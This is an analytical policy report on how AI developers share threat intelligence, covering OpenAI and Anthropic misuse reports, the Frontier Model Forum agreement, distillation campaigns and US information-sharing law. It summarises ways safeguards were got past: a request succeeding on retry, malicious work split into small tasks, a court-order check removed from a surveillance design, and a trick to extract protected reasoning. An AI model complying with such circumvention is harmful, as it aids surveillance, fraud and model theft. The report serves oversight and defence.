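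### What readers and peers receive

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose similar kinds of information but in different amounts. The table compares their main practices. The Anthropic entries are based mostly on its 2026 report because its earlier reports contained less.

| Type of information | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Published for some cases, shared privately in others | Published for many cases, including domains and internet addresses |
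| TTPs | A narrative of how each operation worked | A narrative, often with each stage of the attacker's workflow |
| Attribution | Usually a country of origin, sometimes a named network | From a country to a named company or state agency, often with a level of confidence |
| Banned accounts | Often only "a set" or "a cluster" | An exact number for some cases, but no total for the report |
| Effect | Audience reached, in some cases with a Breakout Scale rating | Breakout Scale for most influence cases, and gains in speed, scale and depth for hacking |
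| Notification | Authorities and other companies, usually unnamed | Authorities and "industry partners", with a few companies named |

Google's series fits these rows less well because its findings may come from Gemini, a Mandiant investigation or other research. A count of banned Gemini accounts, for example, would reveal little about malware that Mandiant found on a victim's computer.

The last row matters most for judging how much companies share with one another, but it is the least informative. Anthropic repeatedly says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". OpenAI gives similarly little detail about what it shared on Rybar, a Russian network whose ChatGPT accounts it banned. The users had sketched a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests, and their most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. United24 Media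 reports that OpenAI shared indicators with other companies and relevant stakeholders, but this doesn't show how many companies OpenAI warned or whether any of them found something as a result.

The Kenyan case is more useful because Anthropic named the company that sent the tip and explained what the tip led to. If companies routinely disclosed both facts, outsiders could begin to count who contributes without learning anything about the users or the detection methods. Some recipients might object to being named, but Anthropic could still have said how many labs it warned about the dating apps.

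Even the facts that companies do publish can be hard to compare, because the companies use different naming systems. Microsoft uses weather names, OpenAI gives operations nicknames, and Anthropic uses numbers, such as GTG-20006. Anthropic links GTG-20006 to the Russian group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, but many of its other cases have no equivalent elsewhere. In June 2025, OpenAI described several suspected schemes to win remote IT jobs by deception, and two months later Anthropic described North Koreans doing much the same with Claude. The two accounts share no identifier that would let readers check whether any of the same people appear in both.

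Ratings can also seem inconsistent within a single report. Anthropic put the Malaysian system in Category Two because its material appeared on several platforms without reaching real communities. It put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the operation's videos had spread beyond the channels that posted them. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the report doesn't give one. An average of such ratings across companies would mean very little.

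Totals can also be misread. In October 2024, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 20 operations. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* described them as attempts to generate fake election content, but OpenAI's report also covered hacking groups that were not generating election content.

### How companies choose their cases

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. Selecting such cases makes sense for warning other companies, which learn more from one new method than from many routine scams. But because of this selection, readers can't use the reports to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. For example, the nine influence cases and six weapons cases in one report don't measure how common influence operations are relative to weapons work.

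Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts is a better guide to ordinary cases. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. Of these accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). However, the study leaves out everyone the safeguards missed. If those safeguards are better at recognizing malware than a spy's innocent-looking questions, 67.3% will be too high an estimate for malicious users as a whole.

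Companies rarely publish how much ordinary activity surrounded the suspicious cases, though this is the most useful comparison. Anthropic did so once, in its biology section. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. Readers of only Anthropic's five detailed cases might have guessed that a much larger share of the research was concerning.

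The number of banned accounts doesn't measure proven harm. Anthropic banned two of the accounts in its biology cases for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. One of these users had designed new toxins and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, but the stated purpose of the work was largely medical. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and to protect them it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

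Some of the most capable attackers may avoid these companies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered accounts linked to China that used invented American and immigrant personas to criticize the US, with no evidence that they reached many people. According to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations, doubted that China would use OpenAI if it were serious about influencing Americans. An American company can read the operators' messages and report them to the US government, so a careful operator would prefer another tool.

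Linvill's point is a strong reason not to treat OpenAI's cases as showing everything China does. But serious groups do use American models. The Russian espionage group evidently thought Claude was worth the risk of discovery. Anthropic's evidence indicates that the group stole email in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and tried to break into the WhatsApp accounts of former high-level Ukrainian officials.

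A low rating for an influence operation can mean either that the operators were unskilled or that Anthropic caught them early. Anthropic often sees an operation while its organizers are still building it, and says it stopped several before they could find an audience. The cases with the widest reach used state media, such as Russian outlets that already had listeners.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. A report can show customers and governments that the company is vigilant. The biology section of Anthropic's report ends by recommending special access programs for trusted users, which Anthropic itself would run. Anthropic also stresses in the report that it found no misuse of its most powerful models apart from one case of distillation.

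Yet parts of the report are unflattering. Anthropic admits that Claude helped Chinese security offices monitor dissidents over many sessions without intervention. In one of these cases, Claude first refused but complied when the user tried again. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another actor, in Iran, who had more success after splitting the work into smaller tasks. These admissions make the report more credible and help rivals, whose models may have the same weaknesses.

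Outsiders seldom see the logs behind these reports, partly because the logs contain users' private conversations and the law restricts their disclosure. They can still check some cases by other means. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa on X that matched text from Claude exactly, and anyone can compare the archived post with the report. It also found that a surveillance system built with Claude closely resembled one in a leaked brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. Outsiders cannot check the biology cases in this way because Anthropic withheld the necessary details.

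### Open-weight models and other blind spots

No provider's report can cover what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Anyone can download such a model, and the developer may not know how many copies exist.

Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, Mali, had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform was meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and could produce a dossier on any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove a check for a court order. The finished platform ran on local models on its own servers, so Anthropic's ban on the account interrupted the design work but did not stop the surveillance.

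Anthropic knew about the local models only because the consultant had used Claude to build the system around them. A Chinese military researcher similarly ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while developing software to choose which air defenses to attack first. An actor who never used a commercial service would not appear in a misuse report.

This makes trends in the reports hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their safeguards and then found half as many phishing operations. Criminals might have given up, but they might equally have moved to downloaded models. The biology platform's developer made a similar move, sending refused questions to more permissive models within weeks.

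Providers also can't review some conversations on their own services. Some business customers use Claude under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their conversations. Companies with confidential data have good reasons to want this. The biology platform used such a service to hide its customers' questions, and its users still reached Claude through partners with these arrangements after Anthropic's bans.

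Other organizations can see some of the misuse that AI companies miss. Mandiant can examine malware after a break-in, and a bank can report a phishing email without knowing what wrote it. If AI companies share threat intelligence only with one another, they will learn more about misuse of commercial models but almost nothing about misuse of other models. An ISAC's members report attacks on themselves, so their reports can cover both kinds of misuse, but they usually can't tell which model the attacker used.

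## The Frontier Model Forum agreement of 2025 and other sharing channels

The main formal channel that AI companies have for sharing only with one another is an agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Forum about 20 months earlier, in July 2023, with a mandate to build such a channel. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year of that time working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they would need.

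### What the members agreed to share

The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in the models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Threats include information about threat actors, their methods and indicators. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

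Banks already share the first two kinds through their ISAC, but the third has no real equivalent there. It is probably also the hardest to share, because a developer that warns its competitors about what its unreleased model can do also tells them how good the model is.

On a plain reading, the agreement leaves out much of what the companies' misuse reports describe. The Forum defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models", and it limits sharing to key risks to national security and public safety. The studio that ran fake dating profiles on Claude broke Anthropic's rules, but it used the model much as any customer would, and its fraud would not count as a national security risk. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan tweets probably fell outside the agreement too. The agreement would cover the chikungunya research and the Russian espionage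 group.

The Forum may apply its definition loosely. It also tried briefings on members' publications and helped notify researchers at other firms about OpenAI's threat reports, which cover many cases of scams and propaganda.

The narrow scope is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that a small set of topics lets it bring together the teams that work on those problems and give them information they can use. A channel open to every kind of misuse would need many more people to read what came in.

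The same publication lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety and security. They include detecting threats, profiling threat actors, testing models and fixing a company's own weaknesses. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may therefore train its model to resist them but may not use them to persuade customers that a rival's product is unsafe. Apart from confidentiality, these limits are the only obligations the Forum describes, and they apply to the recipient. FS-ISAC's rules similarly govern how members handle reports but let them decide whether to submit any.

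It would be hard to prove that a company had broken the limits on use, because an engineer who learns how a competitor's model resists an attack can't forget it when working on another product.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in February 2026, describes the agreement's first year. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, and datasets for testing the answers. In May the Forum said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example.

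All of this is useful, but it mostly concerns weaknesses in models. The Forum describes no case in which one member caught a threat actor because another had warned it.

### What the Forum has not disclosed

The Forum has not published the agreement's text, the number of items members have exchanged or the names of the members that sent them. It calls the sharing voluntary, so there is probably no duty to contribute and no sanction for a member that only reads what others send, but outsiders can't be sure without the text. The Forum also mentions "legal and technical architecture" for confidential exchange but doesn't describe it, so it is unclear whether members load indicators from an automated feed or email one another spreadsheets.

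Keeping the shared material secret makes sense because attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for sharing it. FS-ISAC publishes its operating rules, and a criminal would learn little about any bank from reading them.

The number of items shared would need careful interpretation if the Forum published it. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director argues to a US House subcommittee that channels for the most serious AI risks should prioritize useful information over volume. This is reasonable, because a report of one flaw that affects every member's model is more useful than a list of a thousand outdated internet addresses. Still, the number of members that contributed in a given year would show whether the channel depends on six companies or two.

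In June 2026 Meserole listed the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and said that all of them were party to the agreement. Developers outside the Forum include xAI (the maker of Grok), the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. A threat actor banned by all six members could still choose among these other developers' models.

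In February 2026 the Forum planned to pilot sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. It has not named any candidates. xAI would be an obvious candidate, since threat actors can use Grok for the same things as Claude or ChatGPT. Chinese companies are much less likely to join, because the members accuse some of them of stealing from their models.

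### Sharing on distillation

That accusation prompted the best-reported use of the channel. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect covert distillation. Bloomberg called the collaboration "rare", which suggests that the Forum's other exchanges had not changed how outsiders saw relations between the companies.

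Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three distillation campaigns to Chinese developers. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

A single request in a distillation campaign looks harmless. For example, a user may ask Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many customers do. Anthropic recognizes distillation when variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A developer can miss a campaign if the operators send only part of the traffic to that developer and the rest to its competitors.

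According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies spread their distillation operations over several providers so that no one provider will detect them. The agencies' September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that Moonshot distilled. The agencies say some companies use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks the first. They recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which resell access to many developers' models, compare what they see.

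The Forum can do part of this, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud platforms as well as developing models and could contribute records of both kinds. But no member's main business is aggregation, and according to the advisory, aggregators automatically obscure details about the users behind a request. xAI isn't a member either, so members can't compare their records with Grok's through the Forum.

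In some of its three cases, Anthropic was more confident about who was responsible because industry partners had seen the same actors behave the same way on their own platforms. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities, but it did not say whether these exchanges went through the Forum.

The information also has to move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A warning delayed a week by legal review would have described MiniMax's activity before the switch.

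OpenAI provided a second known use of the Forum that autumn. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models, the internal record of how a model works through a task. The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

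In the CyberScoop article *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI said other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had told groups like the Forum about the incident. This kind of information should be the easiest to share, because other developers could test and fix their models without any details about OpenAI's customers. But OpenAI did not say when it told these groups, and its public account came two months after it had stopped the campaign. If the other members also waited two months to hear about the weakness, their models were open to the same attack throughout that time.

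OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence of the link. Members of the Forum may have seen more than OpenAI published.

Developers have a commercial reason to share intelligence about distillation that they lack for romance scams. A scam's victims are mostly strangers to the developer, and the developer loses hardly any money if the gang moves to a competitor. A distilled model competes with the other members' products as well as the developer's own, so warning them is in the developer's interest. If OpenAI helps Google stop Moonshot from copying Gemini, Moonshot's next model will probably be weaker, which also benefits OpenAI.

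Sharing is also less embarrassing when the developer is the victim. Distillation resembles what banks report to FS-ISAC more than most AI misuse does, because a bank that warns others about phishing is usually a target itself. The reports from 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence that rival AI developers will exchange intelligence when someone is attacking all of them, but much weaker evidence that they will do so for scams, propaganda and surveillance, which mostly harm other people.

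The difference may be smaller than it looks from outside, because the companies have reasons to publicize distillation in particular. Anthropic, for example, cites the three campaigns when arguing for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. A company that privately warned competitors about a jailbreak for biological weapons would have good reason to keep the warning secret. The Forum's collections of jailbreaks suggest that some such warnings exist.

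Cooperation on distillation also carries a legal risk that cooperation against scammers mostly avoids, because the companies are acting together against a competitor. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said it would help most with distillation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring such cooperation.

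Some members may be starting to work more closely with each other than with the rest of the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies named by Bloomberg plan to set up a separate body for AI safety standards, without government oversight, by early 2027. The body might not handle threat intelligence, but it would give the three companies another place to meet without the other members.

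### Channels run by governments and others

Several other arrangements overlap with the Forum's. The table compares who can use them and what they oblige anyone to do.

| Channel | Who may take part | What moves | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | The six member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Limits on how recipients use the information |
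| AI-ISAC (proposed July 2025) | Not yet settled | Threat intelligence on AI security | Nothing yet |
| CISA's AI playbook (January 2025) | Partners in the agency's cyber defense collaborative | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | Nothing, though it sets out protections for what partners share |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing (2024) | Anyone may submit, and accepted members receive the data | Anonymized reports of incidents involving AI systems | No duty to report |
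| Paris Call (November 2026) | The countries and companies that sign | Alerts about serious incidents | A public promise with no deadlines |
| Anthropic–OpenAI statement on cryptography (December 2026) | The two companies, which informed the US government | Weaknesses that their models found in cryptography | Nothing |

The AI-ISAC would be the closest to the banks' model. The Trump administration proposed it in America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, but progress has been slow. At an industry event in February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Andersen also discussed a replacement for the panel through which the government consults critical infrastructure owners, so the government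 was planning the center while still rebuilding its usual way of talking to the industries that would use it.

The center's prospects have probably not improved since then. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA was not part of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

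Some existing organizations would prefer not to have a new center. IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, welcomed the plan's attention to threat intelligence in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, but wanted existing centers to do the work. Meserole also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting from scratch. Both speak for organizations that a new center might compete with. Their argument is still a good one, since FS-ISAC needed years and government money to reach more than a small part of its own sector.

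However, the existing channels leave a gap that an AI-ISAC might fill. The Forum connects AI developers with one another, and each ISAC connects organizations within a sector, such as banks, hospitals or water companies. If Anthropic learns that someone is using Claude to study a certain make of water pump, neither the Forum nor an ISAC gives it an obvious way to warn the people who run the pumps. An AI-ISAC that included both AI developers and water companies could pass the warning on. A simple arrangement between the Forum and the water sector's ISAC could do the same and would take much less time to set up.

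CISA's playbook (2025) is a guide to reporting incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems." CISA wrote it for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with companies and other governments, and it describes what the agency does with the reports. A retailer whose chatbot had leaked customers' addresses could use it to decide what to report. The playbook is less relevant to OpenAI when it finds a scammer using ChatGPT as designed, because no AI system has failed or come under attack.

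MITRE's scheme has a similar focus and is the most open of the six to contributors. MITRE removes names, so a company can report an attack on its AI system without publicizing that the attack succeeded. But the scheme is a poor way to track a particular abuser, because another developer would need the account details, which MITRE would presumably remove too.

The Paris Call is more international than the others. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's report of that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The promise to share alerts therefore does not cover Google and Meta, which are both members of the Forum. The Call also sets no deadline for sending alerts.

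The most recent case involves what the Forum would call a capability of concern. Anthropic and OpenAI used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

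In this case, it was probably right to tell very few people. A bank that learns of a phishing domain can block it that day, but replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years, and anyone who learns of the flaw in the meantime could try to exploit it. Other developers still need to know which kinds of request their models should refuse, because an attacker could ask any capable model to look for the same weakness. The two companies could share that information without describing the flaw.

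### A banned account that reappears at another developer

Most threat actors are much less exotic, and a sharing channel should at least be able to deal with someone who is banned by one company and moves to a competitor. Suppose Company A finds that a customer who claims to be a plant engineer has spent three weeks getting its model to write malware for the controllers that add chlorine to drinking water. Company A closes the account on a Monday. By Wednesday, the same person has opened an account at Company B and pasted in the half-finished code.

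If both companies belong to the Forum, the case should fall within the agreement because it concerns a serious cyber threat to public safety. Company A has several kinds of information that might help Company B recognize the customer.

| What Company A could send | How Company B could use it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Email address, phone number and payment details | Search its account records for a match | The customer registers with new ones or buys an account from a reseller |
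| Internet addresses and the times of use | Look for connections from the same place | Thousands of innocent people may use the same address through a proxy service |
| Fragments of the malware | Search for the same code in its customers' prompts | The model at Company B may already have rewritten it, or Company B may not keep the prompts |
| The cover story and the way the customer divided up the task | Build a detector or brief the people who review suspicious accounts | Real plant engineers ask similar questions |

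The last row describes the customer's TTPs, so it is the most likely to stay useful after the move, but it also takes the most work to use.

The first row raises the most obvious privacy problem. Company A could reduce it by sending a hash of the email address instead. Company B would hash its own customers' addresses and look for matches, so it would learn little about Company A's customers who had never used Company B's service. But the protection is limited, since anyone with a long list of real addresses can hash them all and see which ones match. Hashing also prevents Company B from finding similar addresses, such as one with a single digit changed.

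Company A might delay the warning or never send it. If the customer had been writing fake product reviews instead of malware, the staff might decide that the agreement didn't cover the case. Even with malware, lawyers might want to check whether the company may give a competitor a customer's personal details. And since contributing is voluntary, Company A can decide that its investigators have more urgent work. It has already removed the customer from its own service, so it would gain little directly from preparing the warning.

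Company B then has to decide how much to trust the warning. Suppose Company A was wrong, and the customer really is an engineer whose employer wanted to test the plant's defenses. If Company B closes the new account based only on Company A's warning, the engineer loses access to two of the leading models because of one mistake. The engineer may never learn why, because the warning is confidential, and the Forum has not described any way to correct such an error. Subtly altering the model's answers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI advise in suspected distillation cases, could be even worse, because a customer who received worse answers without knowing it would not think to complain.

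Company B should therefore treat the warning as a reason to investigate. If its staff find the pasted code, they can close the account on their own evidence. They can also tell Company A what they found, such as a new component of the malware, and Company A can search its records for anyone else who has worked on it. This follow-up is easy to forget because both companies have already closed the accounts involved.

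Resellers make this harder. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account in such a network, another took its place. If the supposed engineer had bought access from a network like that, Company A's records would show the network's email address, payment method and internet connection. If Company B searched for these, it might find hundreds of other people.

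In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called A2Z. The following year Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported that the same actor was behind both. OpenAI thanked Anthropic for the public reporting that had allowed it to make the connection, and neither company has disclosed a private warning. Both had signed the Forum's agreement by then, though an influence operation probably fell outside its scope.

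Publishing the case eventually worked, and it would also have informed a developer outside the Forum, but it would have been too slow for the water plant. If Company B were xAI or Mistral, Company A could still contact it directly, as Anthropic did with the labs whose models the dating-app studio was using. But Company A would have to find the right person there, and it would be sharing a customer's details without the Forum's limits on what the recipient may do with them.

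## Laws that protect or discourage sharing

If Company A wants to warn Company B about the supposed plant engineer, its lawyers will ask whether it may give a competitor a customer's details. In the US, the answer depends largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, passed seven years before ChatGPT appeared. The Act allows but doesn't require companies to exchange certain information about attacks on computer systems, and it protects them from lawsuits when they do.

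### What the 2015 Act covers

The Act applies to two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat to a computer system or a weakness in one. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, lists examples including an internet address probing a company's website, a newly discovered software flaw and a technique for breaking into an industrial control system. The legal term is broader than the everyday one because it includes some descriptions of how attackers work. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or limits an attack, such as a firewall rule.

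The Act gives a company several protections if it shares either kind to protect computer systems or the information on them. The broadest is a clause that permits the sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides conflicting privacy statutes. A legal commentary on Mondaq cites the federal Wiretap Act as an example of a law people might otherwise sue under. Companies are also exempt from antitrust claims over the exchange. Public-records laws don't apply to what they give government agencies, and agencies can make only limited use of it in regulatory cases.

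How a company shares an indicator affects how much legal protection it gets. The Act protects the company from liability if it sends the indicator to another company. If it sends the indicator to the government, it gets liability protection only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system or one of a few other approved routes. A company that emails the FBI directly may lose this protection, though it keeps the antitrust and public-records exemptions.

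The Act doesn't shield companies from liability for operating defensive measures, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). Company A would therefore have more protection for sending the warning than Company B would have if it blocked an innocent engineer because of the warning.

Before sharing, a company must remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. In a phishing email, it would usually keep the sender's address and remove the recipients' names. The federal guidance also warns that the Act may not cover the whole contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, though it can cover indicators extracted from the drive. By the same logic, Company A should send the fragments of malware that the engineer pasted in, not three weeks of conversations.

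The Act makes sharing safer for companies, but it does not reward them for sharing or make free-riding any harder. Under one provision, passing an indicator to another organization creates no right to receive similar information in return.

### An address, a prompt and a capability

Whether the Act covers an internet address depends on what the person using it was doing. If someone uses Claude to write malware, Anthropic can probably share the address they connected from, because it helps identify a person who is attacking computer systems. A romance scammer's address probably wouldn't qualify, because the scammer takes people's money by deceiving them and may never try to break into a computer system.

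A prompt used to plan an influence campaign seems to fall outside the Act. For example, the person who asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets about Kenyan politics was not threatening any computer system. The request broke Anthropic's rules, but the Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that "solely" violates a consumer agreement. The definition also excludes anything the First Amendment protects, which could include much political writing. If the same person had also asked for help taking over real people's accounts, which is unauthorized access, Anthropic could share that part of the conversation, but probably not the tweets.

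A finding that a model has a dangerous capability mostly falls outside the Act's definitions too. Suppose Google discovers before release that one of its models can help a novice make a virus more contagious. Other developers would want to know this, but the finding describes neither a flaw in a computer system nor an attack on one. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the Act covers AI-related information only if it meets the existing definitions. CISA also excludes risks to human life and health from the playbook.

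A model's ability to find software flaws is harder to classify. The Act covers each flaw the model finds as a "security vulnerability", but it may not cover the ability itself. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI would have more protection for sharing the details of the cryptographic weaknesses their models found than for a general warning that models can find such weaknesses, although the details are far more dangerous.

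The federal government has since created a separate clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for software flaws that advanced models find. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the White House set it up under an executive order and the Treasury helps manage it. Because it handles software flaws, it offers no obvious place to report someone using a model to run a scam.

It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. The Act applies to methods of defeating a "security control", and a model's training to refuse dangerous requests seems to be one. CISA even requests the adversarial prompt and the model's response in its checklist for reporting AI incidents. But the Act defines security controls in terms of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and their data, whereas a model's refusal to explain how to make nerve gas protects people. Under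 either reading, the Act would cover a jailbreak that makes an email assistant reveal its owner's messages.

It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers distillation. Lawyers could argue that it does because of the fraudulent accounts, or because users tried to extract reasoning that OpenAI keeps secret. The counterargument is that the model was replying to account holders as designed, and the users only broke the terms of service. However, the Act's exclusion for terms-of-service violations applies to consumer agreements, and many software developers buy access to models under commercial contracts.

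Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he told Roll Call that Congress should "absolutely" update them for distillation (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI.

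Companies may still share information that the Act doesn't cover if no other law forbids it, but they have to check those other laws themselves. AI companies have to do this for most information about scams and propaganda.

### Two lapses and an approaching deadline

Companies can't be sure how long the Act will last. It expired on September 30, 2025, after its original ten-year term. Congress revived it on November 12 as part of the bill that ended a government shutdown, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. That extension ran out on January 30, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that President Trump signed another extension on February 3.

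*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February extension was retroactive to the original expiry. Companies that shared indicators during either gap were therefore protected in the end, though they could not have counted on this at the time. A stopgap funding bill later moved the next expiry from September 30 to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

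As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but expires in six days. Another short extension seems likely. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on November 30 that Congress had not finished its annual spending bills and would probably pass another temporary one, lasting until February or March. Previous temporary bills have extended the Act.

A long renewal of the Act has wide support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, firmly opposes it. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defense bill. The House version of that bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't. Paul wants any long renewal to include a ban on government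 pressure on social media companies to remove speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the Act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials. Paul will lose the chair in January because Democrats won the Senate in November.

The lapses provide some evidence of how much legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might share less without it, and that the market for some cybersecurity services "may collapse". But Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

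Daniel's members already had agreements and working habits, so they were among the least likely to stop sharing. AI companies are still building their channels, which makes them more like the newcomers he was worried about. Their willingness to share also matters to the federal government. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the government's approach to AI risks relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the Act supports.

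### Whether antitrust law is a real obstacle

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, and it can forbid them to boycott someone together. Exchanging threat intelligence involves none of these, but it brings competitors into regular private contact. The 2015 Act exempts the sharing of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. When AI companies share other information, they have to rely on ordinary antitrust law and the enforcement agencies' guidance.

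The most helpful document is a joint statement that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2014, before the Act. The agencies said antitrust law should not block legitimate cybersecurity sharing. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans, and that sharing it makes networks safer. They would therefore weigh the benefits of an exchange against any harm to competition, instead of treating the exchange as illegal in itself.

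The statement drew on the agencies' general guidelines for collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. On December 11, 2024, the agencies withdrew those guidelines and advised companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the withdrawal. The agencies left the 2014 statement in place, but a company that wants to share something other than cybersecurity information now has less guidance from the agencies.

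One argument that antitrust law deters AI companies from sharing is that the government isn't the only one who can sue. A private company can too, and if it wins, it collects three times its losses. The antitrust agencies' statements and goodwill wouldn't prevent such a suit. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shared information about a Chinese developer and all cut it off in the same week, the developer could allege a boycott. It might well lose, but a lawsuit between large companies is expensive and the developer could demand years of internal messages, so a cautious lawyer may decide that helping a competitor isn't worth the risk.

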